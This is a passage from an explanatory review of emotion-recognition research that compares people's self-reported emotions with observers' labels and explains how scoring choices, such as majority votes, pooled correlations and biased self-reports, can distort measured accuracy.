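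Some of this gap comes from the procedure. The participants had no training in the categories, and they labelled a chat from over an hour earlier in which they had played a customer with an invented problem. Labat and colleagues treat these labels as reports of felt emotion, but the task was to label messages, and some participants may have labelled the wording instead. The annotators had trained for the work or designed the study, and two had also played the agent, so part of their agreement with each other probably reflects shared rules for using the labels.

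### Counting the majority as the truth

The way researchers score labels can also make speakers look worse at recognising their own emotions than they are. For example, six actors in IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations, watched their improvised scenes and labelled their own emotions. An early analysis treated the outside observers' majority vote as the correct answer. By this standard, the observers were right 79% of the time and the actors 60%.

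In *The expression and perception of emotions* (2008), Busso and Narayanan pointed out that comparing actors and observers against the majority label puts the actors at a disadvantage, because the majority comes from the observers' own votes. Three observers labelled each speaking turn. If an actress labels a turn as frustrated, but two observers call it angry and the third calls it frustrated, the correct answer becomes "angry". Two of the three observers then count as right and the actress counts as wrong.

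If each of the three observers gives one label, any majority must include at least two of them, so their average agreement with the majority can't fall below 67%. Three people picking labels at random would also score at least 67% on the turns where at least two of them happened to match. This minimum doesn't apply to the actors, because their own labels don't count towards the majority. Even so, one actress matched the majority more often than the observers did (79% against 76%), while another matched it only 44% of the time.

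For a fairer test, Busso and Narayanan treated nobody's labels as the truth. They calculated the whole panel's agreement (kappa) with and without each person. Adding an actor lowered kappa in all six cases, from an average of 0.343 to 0.321. Adding an observer raised it in four of six cases.

We can estimate from these figures how well the actors agreed with the observers. Three observers form three pairs, and adding the actor creates three more. If agreement averages 0.321 over all six pairs and 0.343 over the observers' own pairs, it must average about 0.30 over the three pairs that include the actor. So actors agreed with observers only slightly less than observers agreed with one another, and the difference is far smaller than the one between 60% and 79%.

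Part of the remaining difference was vocabulary. The actors chose "other" instead of a listed emotion for 9.6% of turns, compared with 1.4% for the observers, and typed words such as "irritation" and "shocked". The actors also seemed to reserve words like "angry" for stronger emotions, since the turns they called angry had more extreme valence and arousal ratings than those the observers called angry.

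There was no such gap for valence and arousal. The actors' ratings correlated with the observers' average at 0.80 for valence and 0.62 for arousal. When Busso and Narayanan compared each observer with the other two raters, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.59. These correlations measure only whether ratings rose and fell together, because the researchers had first put everyone's ratings on a common scale. In the original valence ratings, 20.4% of the actors' ratings were at one end of the five-point scale, compared with 12.5% of the observers'.

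Actors are a special case because their job is to make emotions visible. These six also rated themselves from the same videos the observers saw. Truong, Neerincx and van Leeuwen (2008) studied more spontaneous emotions in *Assessing agreement of observer- and self-annotations in spontaneous multimodal emotion data*, recording people as they played a multiplayer video game. The players rated their own valence and arousal, and observers rated some of the same material. Agreement among the observers ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, and agreement between the players and the observers was somewhat lower.

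### Partners, peers and trained judges

In Park and colleagues' debates, each student rated their own emotions and their opponent's, and five outsiders rated everyone's. Agreement was low between all three sets of ratings. For arousal, 20 of the 32 students' self-ratings agreed more with the outsiders' ratings than with their opponent's, even though the opponent had taken part in the conversation.

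This is weak evidence that taking part makes people worse observers. If partners and outsiders were equally good, the outsiders would still do better for 20 or more students about one time in nine by chance. The outsiders also had an advantage because Park and colleagues combined the five outside ratings by majority vote, which removes some random error, while each student had only one partner.

We would also expect low agreement in a polite debate. Most ratings were close to neutral, which left little variation to agree on, and Park and colleagues suspect that the students held back their emotions.

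Training makes more difference. Graesser, McDaniel and colleagues (2006), in *Detection of Emotions during Learning with AutoTutor*, studied 28 students who spent 32 minutes with AutoTutor, a program that teaches through conversation. Each student then watched a video of their own face and screen, which stopped every 20 seconds so they could choose from seven states, including boredom, confusion and delight. A week later, they judged another student's video in the same way. Two research assistants, trained to code facial movements and familiar with tutoring, judged all the sessions. Everyone could also mark emotions between the stops. The table gives the kappas.

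| Pair | At the 20-second stops | At moments people chose to mark |
|---|---|---|
| Learner and peer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Learner and each trained judge | 0.11 and 0.13 | 0.31 and 0.24 |
| Peer and each trained judge | 0.11 and 0.15 | 0.36 and 0.37 |
| The two trained judges | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The trained judges agreed with the learners more than the peers did, but they agreed with each other far more. At the moments people chose to mark, the judges agreed with an untrained peer slightly more than with the learner. Those moments probably involved stronger or more visible emotions, which would explain why the observers agreed about them. Each pair had only 78 to 180 such moments, so small differences in agreement there mean little.

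The trained judges had watched whole sessions. For *When Human Coders (and Machines) Disagree on the Meaning of Facial Affect*, Hoque, el Kaliouby and Picard took moments from ten AutoTutor sessions where both judges had agreed on the label, and cut an eight-second clip around each one. Three new coders watched the clips in random order and chose the judges' label only 38% to 50% of the time, with kappas of 0.25 to 0.38, although they still recognised delight well. The positive kappas mean the coders did better than chance, and imply a chance level below 20%, although Hoque and colleagues put chance at 51% and describe the results as below it.

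The new coders couldn't see whether a student had just received a hint or a rebuke, and they had no time to learn what that student's face usually looked like. They may also have had less training. Many emotion recognition systems learn from similarly short clips, labeled by people who saw much more than the clip.

### Does disagreement mean the person is wrong?

Two labels contradict each other only if they answer the same question about the same moment and use the words in the same way. If the presenter reports what she felt and her colleagues report how she came across, "anxious" and "bored" can both be right. Many of the disagreements above may not be contradictions. A customer who didn't label "thanks" as gratitude and an annotator who did may have meant different things by "gratitude".

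If the colleagues were asked how she felt, somebody is wrong, but we can't tell who from the disagreement alone. The colleagues could hear her voice and see her face, but she felt the sensations that made her hands shake and knows that she lay awake worrying about the new client. Her label is better evidence unless there is a reason to doubt it, such as a manager who will read the form.

Park and colleagues give three reasons why people's reports may not match what others see: people hide their emotions, aren't fully aware of them, or have trouble interpreting and describing them. Someone who hides an emotion can still label it accurately, so only the other two reasons cast doubt on the self-label. Agreement scores alone can't show which of the three caused a mismatch.

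Disagreement between self-labels and observers' labels doesn't show which are wrong, and assuming that self-labels are correct doesn't settle the matter. Busso and Narayanan assumed that the actors' own labels were closer than the observers' to the emotions the actors had meant to convey. They acknowledge that their conclusions depend on this assumption, and that people may not be aware of their own emotional state.

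None of these studies deliberately recruited spouses or close friends as observers, who would probably have the best chance of correcting someone's self-label. When Schwitzgebel's wife saw that he was angry about the dishes, she knew from years of experience how he looks when he is angry, whereas a crowdworker reading a stranger's post has no experience of that person.

### Does agreement among observers make them right?

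Agreement among observers can be good evidence of what an actor was trying to express. In the Italian recordings that Giordano and colleagues studied, all five listeners chose the same emotion for 1,792 of the 6,902 clips, and it was always the one the actor had been told to perform. When one emotion led with only two of the five votes, it matched the instruction less than half the time. But the actors were trying to make the emotion recognisable, and the listeners' choices were compared with the instruction rather than with what the actors felt.

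Outside the studio, observers can all make the same mistake because they rely on the same misleading cue. Suppose 100 presenters speak in a slow, level voice. Forty are bored, and the other 60 are calm or hiding their nerves. If everyone who hears such a voice thinks the speaker is bored, twenty listeners will agree about all 100 presenters but be right about only 40, the same number as a single listener.

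Readers of social media posts seem to share some of their mistakes in this way. In Bagdon and colleagues' study, taking the majority vote of three readers raised the F1 against the author's label only from 0.47 to 0.48. If we treat F1 as a simple hit rate and assume independent mistakes spread evenly over the other five emotions, the vote should have raised it to about 0.56. The readers' descriptions of what had happened to the author also resembled each other more than they resembled the author's, apparently because the readers had filled in the missing details in similar ways.

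Training can make judges agree more without making them more accurate. Two judges who learn that a lowered brow means confusion will agree whenever they see one, even when the student is only squinting at the screen. The AutoTutor judges' training probably helped them somewhat, since they matched the learners' own labels better than the peers did. But we can't tell from their kappa of 0.71 with each other how often they were right about what a learner felt. Graesser and colleagues say they are uncertain whether the learner or the expert should be the standard.

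Agreement between the person and the observers is stronger evidence, provided they choose their labels independently. When people label their own feelings from a video of themselves, their labels are only partly independent, because watching the footage can lead them to judge themselves as an observer would.

### Working out why the labels differ

Researchers can detect concealment most easily by asking people both what they felt and what they tried to show. If observers' labels match the second answer better than the first, the person probably hid the feeling successfully. The labels the presenter's colleagues gave matched neither answer, so her case involves both concealment and a misreading.

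People may express an emotion less clearly when it isn't the one they mainly felt. The two emotions differed in about a tenth of Bagdon and colleagues' posts, and on those posts readers' F1 for the expressed emotion was 0.25 lower than on the full set. The drop was close to zero for surprise and 0.46 for joy, although there were few joyful posts. Readers may have picked up traces of the original feeling, or the posts may have been ambiguous.

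To test for missing context, researchers can give observers more information and see whether their labels move closer to the person's own. Bagdon and colleagues asked writers and readers to describe the event behind each post, then sorted the posts into four groups by how similar the descriptions were. Readers' F1 rose from 0.34 in the least similar group to 0.61 in the most similar, which is still far from consistently matching the writers. Posts that describe an event clearly may also express emotions more clearly, so this doesn't prove that knowing about the event improved readers' labels.

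More context can also improve agreement without making anyone more perceptive. An observer who learns that a woman has just lost her job may label her as sad because most people would be. If she labels her own feelings weeks later and also relies on how people usually feel about losing a job, the two labels will match even if she mainly felt relief that day.

Self-labels and observers' labels can differ because the two groups are answering different questions. This cause is the simplest to fix and probably the easiest to overlook. A participant in a test of *PAIR* (2026), a conversational companion that estimates users' emotions from what they say, distinguished venting from actually being angry. An observer can therefore be right that a rant sounds angry even when the speaker isn't. Researchers can reduce such mismatches by giving everyone the same question, definitions and stretch of material.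 They should also allow answers such as "other", because forcing an irritated actor to choose between "angry" and "frustrated" creates a disagreement that has little to do with perception.

That leaves plain error. Both sides make random mistakes, so their labels would differ somewhat even if they were judging exactly the same thing. For ratings on a scale, we can estimate how well they should agree:

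expected correlation = √(reliability of self-ratings × reliability of observer's ratings)

Suppose two observers' ratings correlate at 0.50, which we can take as the reliability of one observer. If the person's own ratings measure the same thing with a reliability of 0.73, as in Dejonckheere and colleagues' study, they should correlate with each observer's at √(0.73 × 0.50) = 0.60, which is higher than the correlation between the observers. But Truong and colleagues found that players agreed with observers less than the observers agreed with each other. Either the players' ratings were noisier than a single observer's, or the players and observers weren't rating quite the same thing.

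The same formula suggests that random error can't explain much of the gap in the customer-service study. Agreement was 0.61 among annotators and 0.21 between annotators and participants. For random error alone to explain the gap, the participants' labels would need a reliability of about 0.07 (0.21² / 0.61), meaning they labeled their messages almost at random. This is only a rough guide, because alpha for categories isn't a correlation. More likely, the participants and annotators used the labels differently, or the annotators shared mistakes about what the customers felt. Asking the participants to label the same messages twice would show how much of the gap was due to random error.

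## How well systems predict self-reported emotion

Systems trained on observers' labels predict people's own valence ratings moderately well, but sometimes can't predict their arousal ratings at all. Systems trained on self-reports can do better, but some of their success comes from learning how each person usually answers, or from recognising what people were doing when they gave the rating.

### From listeners' labels to speakers' own ratings

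El-Tawil and colleagues trained a speech system and two text systems on listeners' labels for 237 hours of podcasts. They tested the systems on MuSE, where people talked for about two minutes and rated their own emotions, and on the part of IEMOCAP in which actors rated replays of their own scenes. The table gives the speech system's CCCs. The last column shows how closely the human observers' ratings matched the speakers' own.

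| Collection and rating | System and observers | System and speakers | Observers and speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, arousal | 0.48 | 0.03 | −0.18 |
| MuSE, valence | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| IEMOCAP, arousal | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.78 |

Although the system's score dropped from 0.48 to 0.03, the observers did no better. A system that perfectly copied their average arousal rating for each MuSE monologue would have scored −0.18 against the speakers' own ratings. In IEMOCAP, the system came almost as close to the actors' arousal ratings as the observers did.

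For valence in IEMOCAP, however, the system was much less accurate than the observers. The observers had watched video of the scenes, while the system had only audio of speaking turns that averaged 4.3 seconds.

The text systems predicted valence in MuSE better than the speech system did. They scored 0.62 and 0.64 against observers' ratings, and 0.32 and 0.31 against speakers' own ratings. The language model gpt-oss-20B scored 0.34 against speakers' ratings with no extra training. All three scores against speakers are low and close to the observers' 0.35, so a system given only the words of a monologue can judge valence about as well as strangers can.

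El-Tawil and colleagues think the replay also helps explain why the systems' scores held up better in IEMOCAP than in MuSE. But the collections differ in other ways. IEMOCAP's scenes were acted, and its actors rated each short turn, while MuSE's speakers gave one rating for a whole monologue. Comparing the two collections can't show which of these differences matters most.

Training the systems further on the actors' self-ratings lowered the speech system's score for predicting valence in MuSE from 0.26 to 0.04. One text system improved slightly and the other got slightly worse. No system scored above 0.13 for arousal. Self-reports from a few actors therefore seem to be a poor substitute for self-reports from ordinary speakers.

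### When the content matters to the speaker

The systems predicted valence much better for some passages than for others. El-Tawil and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B score each passage from 1 to 5 for its personal significance to the speaker, based on factors such as whether the content was real or hypothetical. If a presenter said "the second chart shows March", the passage would presumably score low, while "I thought we were going to lose this client" would score high.

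At level 5, the same model's valence predictions had a CCC of 0.8 in MuSE and 0.7 in IEMOCAP. At levels 1 and 2, the scores were near zero in MuSE and about 0.25 in IEMOCAP. The researchers think this may be because people show their feelings more openly when they talk about things that matter to them.

A wider spread of feelings could also produce this result. Suppose a system's predictions differ from people's ratings by a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the CCC is 0.33. If they have a standard deviation of 2, the CCC is 0.89, although the errors are just as large. Significant passages may include more very pleasant and very unpleasant feelings, which would raise the CCC. El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no correlation between significance and valence in MuSE (0.01), but that doesn't rule out a wider spread, because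 very pleasant and very unpleasant feelings would cancel out in the correlation.

The same language model judged the significance of the passages and made the predictions, so it may have given high scores to passages whose wording made the emotion obvious. The researchers checked a random 10% of the significance scores for obvious errors, but did not have experts score the passages.

The finding could still be useful, because a developer can score significance without knowing what the speaker felt. A system could then make a prediction for the presenter's remark about the client and leave the remark about the chart unlabelled.

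### Predicting ratings from what people write

SemEval-2026 Task 2 was a competition to predict self-reports from text. Service-industry workers in the United States answered the question "How are you feeling?" with a short essay or a list of feeling words. They also rated their valence on five levels and their arousal on three. One worker wrote "Tired, Exhausted, Lonely, Sad, Depressed" and rated their valence one step below the middle and their arousal at the lowest level. The training data contained 2,764 entries from 137 people, and the test data 1,737 from 91 people.

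*UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that ranked first among 25 teams. To label a new entry, the researchers gave GPT-5 examples of labelled entries, using ones by the same writer if the training data included any. GPT-5 then chose a description for the new entry, such as "somewhat jittery" or "content, calm", and the researchers converted it to numbers.

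One system's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for arousal, compared with 0.557 and 0.299 for the organisers' simple baseline. Its arousal score was the best in the competition, and its valence score was sixth. Tee's (2026) system, described in *Khaleesiyali at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, combined a smaller language model with a dictionary of emotion words. It averaged 0.547 across the two dimensions, against about 0.61 for the winner.

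GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, so newer ones may score higher. But for valence, a much smaller language model, DistilBERT, did almost as well. Noor, Latif and colleagues (2026) trained it on the same competition data in *From Affect Prediction to Affect Forecasting*. Using only the text, it reached 0.659 for valence and 0.440 for arousal. This suggests that the remaining valence errors come less from misunderstanding the text than from what people leave out of it and from random error in their ratings, which limits even a perfect system.

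Matching a person's label more closely can also make a system worse at describing the feeling. One worker wrote "Happy, Respected, Hopeful, Energy, Active" but rated their valence in the middle of the scale. A language model given examples from other people predicted the highest valence. When given this worker's earlier entries instead, it predicted the middle, which matched the label.

Hryhoryeva and colleagues describe this as adapting to the worker's stable valence. However, middle valence with high arousal is labeled "Active" on the grid of feelings behind the ratings. The worker may have picked that word to describe an energetic day, without meaning that it was neither pleasant nor unpleasant. If so, the prediction that was counted as wrong was the better description.

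The workers' texts are also self-reports. Someone who writes that she is exhausted and sad, and then gives a low valence rating, has answered much the same question twice. Predicting the rating from the text therefore shows only that her two answers are consistent. Inferring a feeling from how someone sounds in a meeting is a different and probably harder task.

### Learning a person's usual answer

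A system can get a good score by learning which people generally feel better than others, without detecting when someone feels better or worse than usual. Ganesan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences*, therefore recommend reporting two scores. For the between-person score, researchers average each person's ratings and predictions separately, then compare these averages across people. For the within-person score, they compare predictions with ratings for each person, then average the results.

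Suppose the presenter rates her mood 1, 2 and 3 on three days, and a more cheerful colleague rates his 3, 4 and 5. A system that always outputs 2 for her and 4 for him matches both averages. If a developer pools the six ratings, they correlate with the predictions at 0.77, even though the predictions don't reflect any change in either person's mood from day to day.

Ganesan and colleagues show how large this effect can be, using 17,051 video diaries from 238 people who also rated their post-traumatic stress symptoms each day. When the system predicted symptoms on later days for people it had learned from, the pooled correlation was 0.66, the between-person correlation was 0.96, and the within-person correlation was only 0.30. For new people, the between-person correlation fell to 0.45, while the within-person correlation was almost unchanged at 0.29. Learning from someone's earlier diaries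 helped the system predict that person's usual level of symptoms, but hardly helped it predict how they changed from day to day. Emotions may change faster than these symptoms, but the same scoring problem applies to both.

Testing a system on the same people it was trained on can hide its failure on new people. In a smaller test with 20 people, Ganesan and colleagues first split the diaries at random, so the same people appeared in the training and test data. The system's average error was 0.52 points, compared with 0.66 for always guessing the training average. When they tested it on new people, its error was 0.76, worse than the 0.62 for always guessing the average.

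The organisers of the SemEval competition combined the between-person and within-person correlations into one composite score. They converted both to a scale suited to averaging, known as Fisher's z, took the average and converted it back. Noor and colleagues report the separate parts for several methods:

| Method | Valence: between | Valence: within | Valence: composite | Arousal: between | Arousal: within | Arousal: composite |
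|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the person's last three ratings | 0.84 | −0.09 | 0.51 | 0.79 | −0.08 | 0.46 |
| Text only | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Text and the person's identity | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The first method ignores the text. It was best at capturing differences between people and useless at tracking how each person's feelings changed, yet its composite score for arousal was slightly higher than those of the two text systems. It also needs people to keep rating their own feelings, which emotion recognition is supposed to make unnecessary.

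The text systems did track changes within a person. A within-person correlation of 0.59 for valence means that the predictions account for roughly a third (0.59 squared) of the variation in a typical person's ratings. This is better evidence of emotion recognition than the composite score, although the systems' input was people's own descriptions of how they felt.

In the same data, lasting differences between people accounted for 33% of the variation in valence and 16% of the variation in arousal. A system that learned only each person's average would therefore fail to explain most of the variation in both.

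Noor and colleagues also found larger errors for unusual states. On a scale with only three levels, their most elaborate system, which also used people's previous ratings, was off by an average of 0.80 points for high arousal and 0.29 for moderate arousal. High-arousal entries were rare in the training data, and the system's predictions tended towards the middle. This could be a serious weakness in a mental-health app, where unusual days may matter most.

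### Forecasting the next rating

Another part of the competition asked teams to predict how much a person's rating would change by the next entry. Knowing only the person's current rating was enough to do well:

| Method | Correlation for valence | Correlation for arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Current rating only | 0.615 | 0.670 |
| Current rating and text | 0.430 | 0.405 |
| Winning system | 0.675 | 0.683 |

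The winning system used recent ratings, the previous change and a small set of numbers learned for each person. Hryhoryeva and colleagues tried adding text, but their best versions did not use it. When Noor and colleagues removed the text from one of their forecasting systems, its correlation for valence rose from 0.32 to 0.68.

The winning system could have achieved this without modelling how moods develop. After a six on a die, the next roll will probably be lower, and after a one it will probably be higher. A forecaster who predicts a fall after high rolls and a rise after low ones will get a correlation of 0.71 with the actual changes, although each roll has no influence on the next. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

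The same calculation works for ratings. If consecutive ratings correlate at r and their spread stays the same, a forecaster who uses only the current rating should get:

correlation with the change = √((1 − r) / 2)

Noor and colleagues found that consecutive ratings in the training data correlated at 0.337 for valence and 0.239 for arousal. With these correlations, the formula gives expected baseline scores of 0.58 and 0.62, close to the actual scores of 0.615 and 0.670. Regression to the mean could therefore explain nearly all of the baseline's success. Random error in the ratings adds to the effect, because an unusually high rating is more likely to contain an upward error that won't be repeated.

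Those correlations between consecutive ratings also come mostly from differences between people. A usually cheerful person's next rating is likely to be high, even if the morning's mood has gone by the evening. Within the same person, the correlations were about zero (0.004 for valence and −0.049 for arousal), with a typical gap of about six and a half hours between entries. Estimates from short series tend to be slightly too low, so some feelings may have carried over from one entry to the next, but probably not much.

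The winning system's advantage is hard to interpret because the forecasting test had only 46 people, with one prediction each. Hryhoryeva and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences between systems. Their own system's average error was slightly smaller than the baseline's for valence (1.12 points against 1.17) and slightly larger for arousal (0.69 against 0.64).

The comparison also provides little evidence about whether text is useful for detecting current feelings. "I'm dreading tomorrow's talk" describes how the presenter feels now and suggests how she will feel tomorrow, but most entries may give no clue about future feelings. With so few training examples, a forecasting system given extra information about wording can learn coincidental patterns.

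### One classroom, two kinds of label

Researchers can test how much the choice of label matters by training separate systems on self-reports and on observers' labels for the same people. Zambrano, Nasiar and colleagues did this in *Says Who?* with 124 middle-school students who played a computer game about a disease outbreak. A character in the game texted the students to ask how they felt, mostly when they reached certain milestones, and they chose from six states, such as "bored" and "focused". Two trained observers also watched the class and recorded similar states. The study produced 547 self-reports and 1,716 observations.

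Students said they were focused 29% of the time and bored 32% of the time, while observers labelled them as concentrating more than 80% of the time and bored about 5%. A bored student who keeps working can look focused. But the labels also often described different moments, because students mostly answered at milestones while observers sampled the whole lesson.

The researchers then trained detectors for each state on records of what students did in the game, such as how long they read or where they went. They measured performance partly with the area under the curve (AUC). For boredom, the AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bored moment higher than a randomly chosen moment without boredom. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

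Detectors trained on self-reports and detectors trained on observations had similar AUCs, at 0.67 to 0.79 and 0.67 to 0.80 respectively. But when Zambrano and colleagues ran both sets on the same 15,964 short stretches of play, their outputs were only weakly related. The two happiness detectors correlated at 0.24 and the two boredom detectors at 0.09. The self-report boredom detector correlated more strongly with the observation-based confusion detector (0.17) than with the observation-based boredom detector.

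Some of this disagreement would have occurred even if students and observers had meant the same thing by "bored", because all the detectors made many mistakes and two weak detectors of the same state will often disagree. Zambrano and colleagues also found that students with more boredom according to either detector had less interest in the game. More boredom according to the self-report detector was also associated with students having less confidence in their ability, while more boredom according to the observer detector was associated with learning less (a correlation of −0.39 with learning gains).

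Zambrano and colleagues suggest that self-reports capture more of students' underlying motivation, while observations capture more of what is happening in the moment. The evidence for this is limited. The self-report detector also correlated negatively with learning (−0.23), though not statistically significantly, so the two detectors may not differ in how well they predict learning.

For boredom, the detector trained on observers' labels scored higher than the one trained on self-reports (an AUC of 0.80 against 0.67) after the researchers adjusted the observations so that boredom was equally common in both. They take this as a sign that observers labelled boredom more consistently than students did. Observers had to reach a set level of agreement with a trainer before taking part, while each student decided what "bored" meant. But consistent labels are easier to predict whether or not they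 match what the students felt.

### Watches, glasses and body sensors

Wearable devices could avoid one limit of text because they can record someone who isn't describing a feeling. The results so far are mixed. In a small early study, *Decoding Emotional Valence from Wearables*, Grzeszczyk, Lisowska and colleagues (2023) gave 15 people smartwatches and asked them to rate ten emotions several times a day for two weeks. A system using their pulse data distinguished high from low positive feelings with 65% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

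The researchers left out middling ratings, which made even that modest result easier to achieve than it would be in daily life. They also trained the system on the first two-thirds of each person's responses and tested it on the rest, so it may have learned that people with certain heart rates tended to give higher ratings, without detecting changes in anyone's mood. Overall negative feelings did not correlate significantly with the pulse measurements.

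Devices that also record eyes and head movements have had better results. For *egoEMOTION*, Jammot, Braun and colleagues (2025) recorded 43 people as they watched nine film clips and did seven activities, such as playing a horror game and eating unpleasant jelly beans. Participants wore glasses with eye cameras, motion sensors and a pulse sensor, and separate sensors for their heart, breathing and skin conductance. After each task, they rated their valence, arousal and sense of control, and divided 100% among nine options such as fear, amusement and "neutral".

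| Signals | High or low ratings, average F1 | Strongest of nine emotions, average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Heart, breathing and skin sensors | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Glasses | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Everything | 0.75 | 0.46 |

Head movement alone reached 0.44 for the nine emotions, almost as high as all the signals together. The system may therefore have been recognising the task instead of the feeling. Jammot and colleagues tested it on people who were not in the training data, but everyone did the same 16 tasks. A system could learn to recognise someone eating jelly beans and predict "disgust", which would usually match the report.

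Jammot and colleagues discuss the claim that the system recognised only obvious actions. They point out that head movement predicted emotions better during the film clips, when everyone was doing the same thing, than during the activities. This is a good reply, but the system could have recognised the clips rather than the emotions. Pupils respond to light as well as emotion, so the eye cameras might have picked up differences in brightness between a frightening clip and an amusing one.

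*GroupAffect-4* (Seikavandi, Modica and colleagues, 2026) recorded 40 people in meetings of four as they made a decision, negotiated, generated ideas and played a game about sharing money. Everyone wore a wrist sensor, eye-tracking glasses and a microphone, and rated their feelings during the tasks. A system then predicted these ratings from the recordings and the participants' scores on a personality questionnaire. On new groups, its AUC was 0.66 for valence and 0.53 for arousal. For dominance, without the personality scores, it was 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

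These figures are probably too high. Seikavandi and colleagues adjusted each person's measurements using all four tasks, including the ones they later tested, before dividing the data into training and test groups. They acknowledge that this biases their estimates. The weak arousal result is still notable because the sensors recorded heart activity, skin conductance and pupil size, which researchers often use as signs of arousal. A few ratings per task may have been too sparse to match signals that change from moment to moment.

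The system could have predicted valence partly by recognising the negotiation task. People felt much worse during the negotiation than during the other tasks, and in a separate test the sensor data identified which of the four tasks a person was doing 64% of the time. A system that recognised the negotiation and predicted low valence for everyone in it would often be right. A better test would compare people doing the same task, for example by checking whether the system could identify which of four negotiators felt worst.

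## When a self-report can serve as ground truth

Whether a self-report is the right label depends on which claim about emotion a system's output is meant to support. "This person feels anxious", "this person sounds anxious" and "others would take this person to be anxious" can each be true while the other two are false, so a developer has to decide on the claim before choosing labels to train or score the system.

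### Matching the label to the claim

An app that offers breathing exercises to anxious people has to detect what they feel, while a practice tool that warns a presenter when her voice sounds anxious has to detect how she sounds. The warning may be right even if she says she felt calm, because a cold or too much coffee can make a calm person's voice shake. A third kind of tool predicts how a client will see her, which may also depend on things her voice doesn't convey, such as the client's knowledge that the project is late.

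| Claim | Labels that test it | What her report of her feelings can show |
|---|---|---|
| She feels anxious | Her own report | Whether the claim is right, apart from errors in the report |
| She sounds anxious | Judgements by people who hear only her voice | Whether her voice matched her feeling |
| Others would take her to be anxious | Judgements by people like the client, with the same information | Whether their impression would be correct |

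Developers don't always choose labels this way. In *Unrequited Emotions*, Wong, Talat and colleagues (2026) surveyed speech emotion recognition research and found that papers often name appealing uses such as healthcare, but that the commonly used datasets don't reflect those settings.

Even when self-reports are the right kind of label, people need a fair chance to contradict the system. *MathBuddy* (2025) describes a maths tutor that labelled learners' emotions. At the end, learners reviewed their messages and corrected any labels they thought were wrong. By this measure, the tutor was right 60% of the time. It identified 98% of the negative emotions but often missed neutral and positive ones. The 60% figure may be too high, because a tired learner might leave a doubtful label uncorrected. Asking learners for their own label before showing them the tutor's would avoid this.

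Two datasets can also use the same word for different things. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) took classifiers trained on different text collections and ran them on the same texts. One labelled 71% of the texts as fearful and another only 8%, though they largely agreed on which texts were more fearful than others. Moving the threshold for labelling a text fearful fixed most of that mismatch, but it couldn't fix a larger problem. The classifiers lost 55% of their ability to tell texts apart when tested on another collection's labels.

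### Random errors in yes-or-no labels

Once the label fits the claim, the next concern is what kind of errors it contains. Suppose that 1,000 people answer "Were you tense?" and a random 20% of them tick the wrong box. A system that detects tension perfectly will agree with the other 80%, so it scores 80%. A system that is right 90% of the time scores:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The second term is there because the system gets credit when it and the person make the same mistake. Random error has shrunk the gap between the two systems from 10 points to 6, but the better system still wins. A developer who knows the error rate can also recover the true accuracy:

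true accuracy = (score − error rate) / (1 − 2 × error rate) = (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.90

A larger test reduces this problem. Luck typically moves a score by about 4 points in a test with 100 recordings, but by only about 0.4 points in a test with 10,000, so the ranking of the systems becomes clear.

The same is true in training. If a fifth of the labels are wrong and a system has only five similar-sounding recordings, all of tense people, the wrong labels will outnumber the right ones about 6% of the time, and the system may learn that such voices are calm. With 100 recordings, this will practically never happen, so the system can learn to detect tension correctly despite the wrong labels.

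### Errors that lean one way

Now suppose the 1,000 people work in two offices, with 200 tense and 300 calm people in each. In the north office the forms are anonymous and everyone answers accurately. In the south office a manager reads the forms, and 150 of the 200 tense people report that they are fine. One system detects tension perfectly in both offices, while another does so in the north office but outputs "fine" for everyone in the south.

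| | Detects tension everywhere | Copies the south office's habit |
|---|---|---|
| Labels matched, north office | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Labels matched, south office | 350 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Score | 85% | 95% |
| True accuracy | 100% | 80% |

The worse system scores higher, and it needs no information about managers or forms to do so, because it could learn to recognise the south office from the echo in its meeting room.

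Collecting 100,000 recordings in the same way would leave the scores at 85% and 95%, and would only make the developer more confident in the wrong system. A model trained on the extra recordings would learn the habit more precisely. A few hundred anonymous reports from the south office would be far more useful.

The developer could also compare the results for the two offices. If the first system disagrees with the labels mainly when it detects tension in the south office, the forms are a plausible cause. But the system might also be less accurate there, perhaps because of a different accent or microphone.

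According to *Generalizable machine learning for stress monitoring from wearable devices* (2022), systems trained on the experimenter's schedule of stressful and restful periods were significantly more accurate than systems trained on self-reported or observed stress. People may have failed to report some of their stress, as the review suggests, but a schedule is also easier to predict, because a system can recognise a stressful task without detecting whether anybody found it stressful.

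### Asking again and asking sooner

Repeating a question reduces random error and lets a developer measure it. If people tick the wrong box 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, their two answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). A developer who sees that much disagreement can infer the 20% error rate. Taking the majority of three answers would cut the share of wrong labels to about 10%. Repetition makes the survey longer, though, and people who remember their first answer will seem more reliable than they are. It also doesn't correct consistent errors like those in the south office, where a tense employee would tick "fine" all three times.

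Asking people sooner how they felt reduces a systematic error, because as their memories fade they rely more on the most intense moments and on beliefs about themselves. The evidence for this is fairly good, since many studies have compared momentary reports with later ones. But prompts for momentary reports interrupt people and can change what they feel.

In *Recovering Individual Emotional States from Sparse Ratings Using Collaborative Filtering*, Jolly, Farrens and colleagues (2022) propose asking each person for fewer emotion ratings. Their method estimates the missing ratings from those of people who answered the other questions similarly. To test it, they collected complete sets of ratings, including second-by-second ratings from 203 people watching emotional stories, then hid some and tried to recover them.

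Filling in a person's missing ratings from those of similar people saves effort, but it can't reveal a reaction that similar people don't share. If most people understate their fear, the filled-in ratings will too. Developers should clearly mark these ratings as predicted self-reports, because a system trained on them would be learning from another system's predictions.

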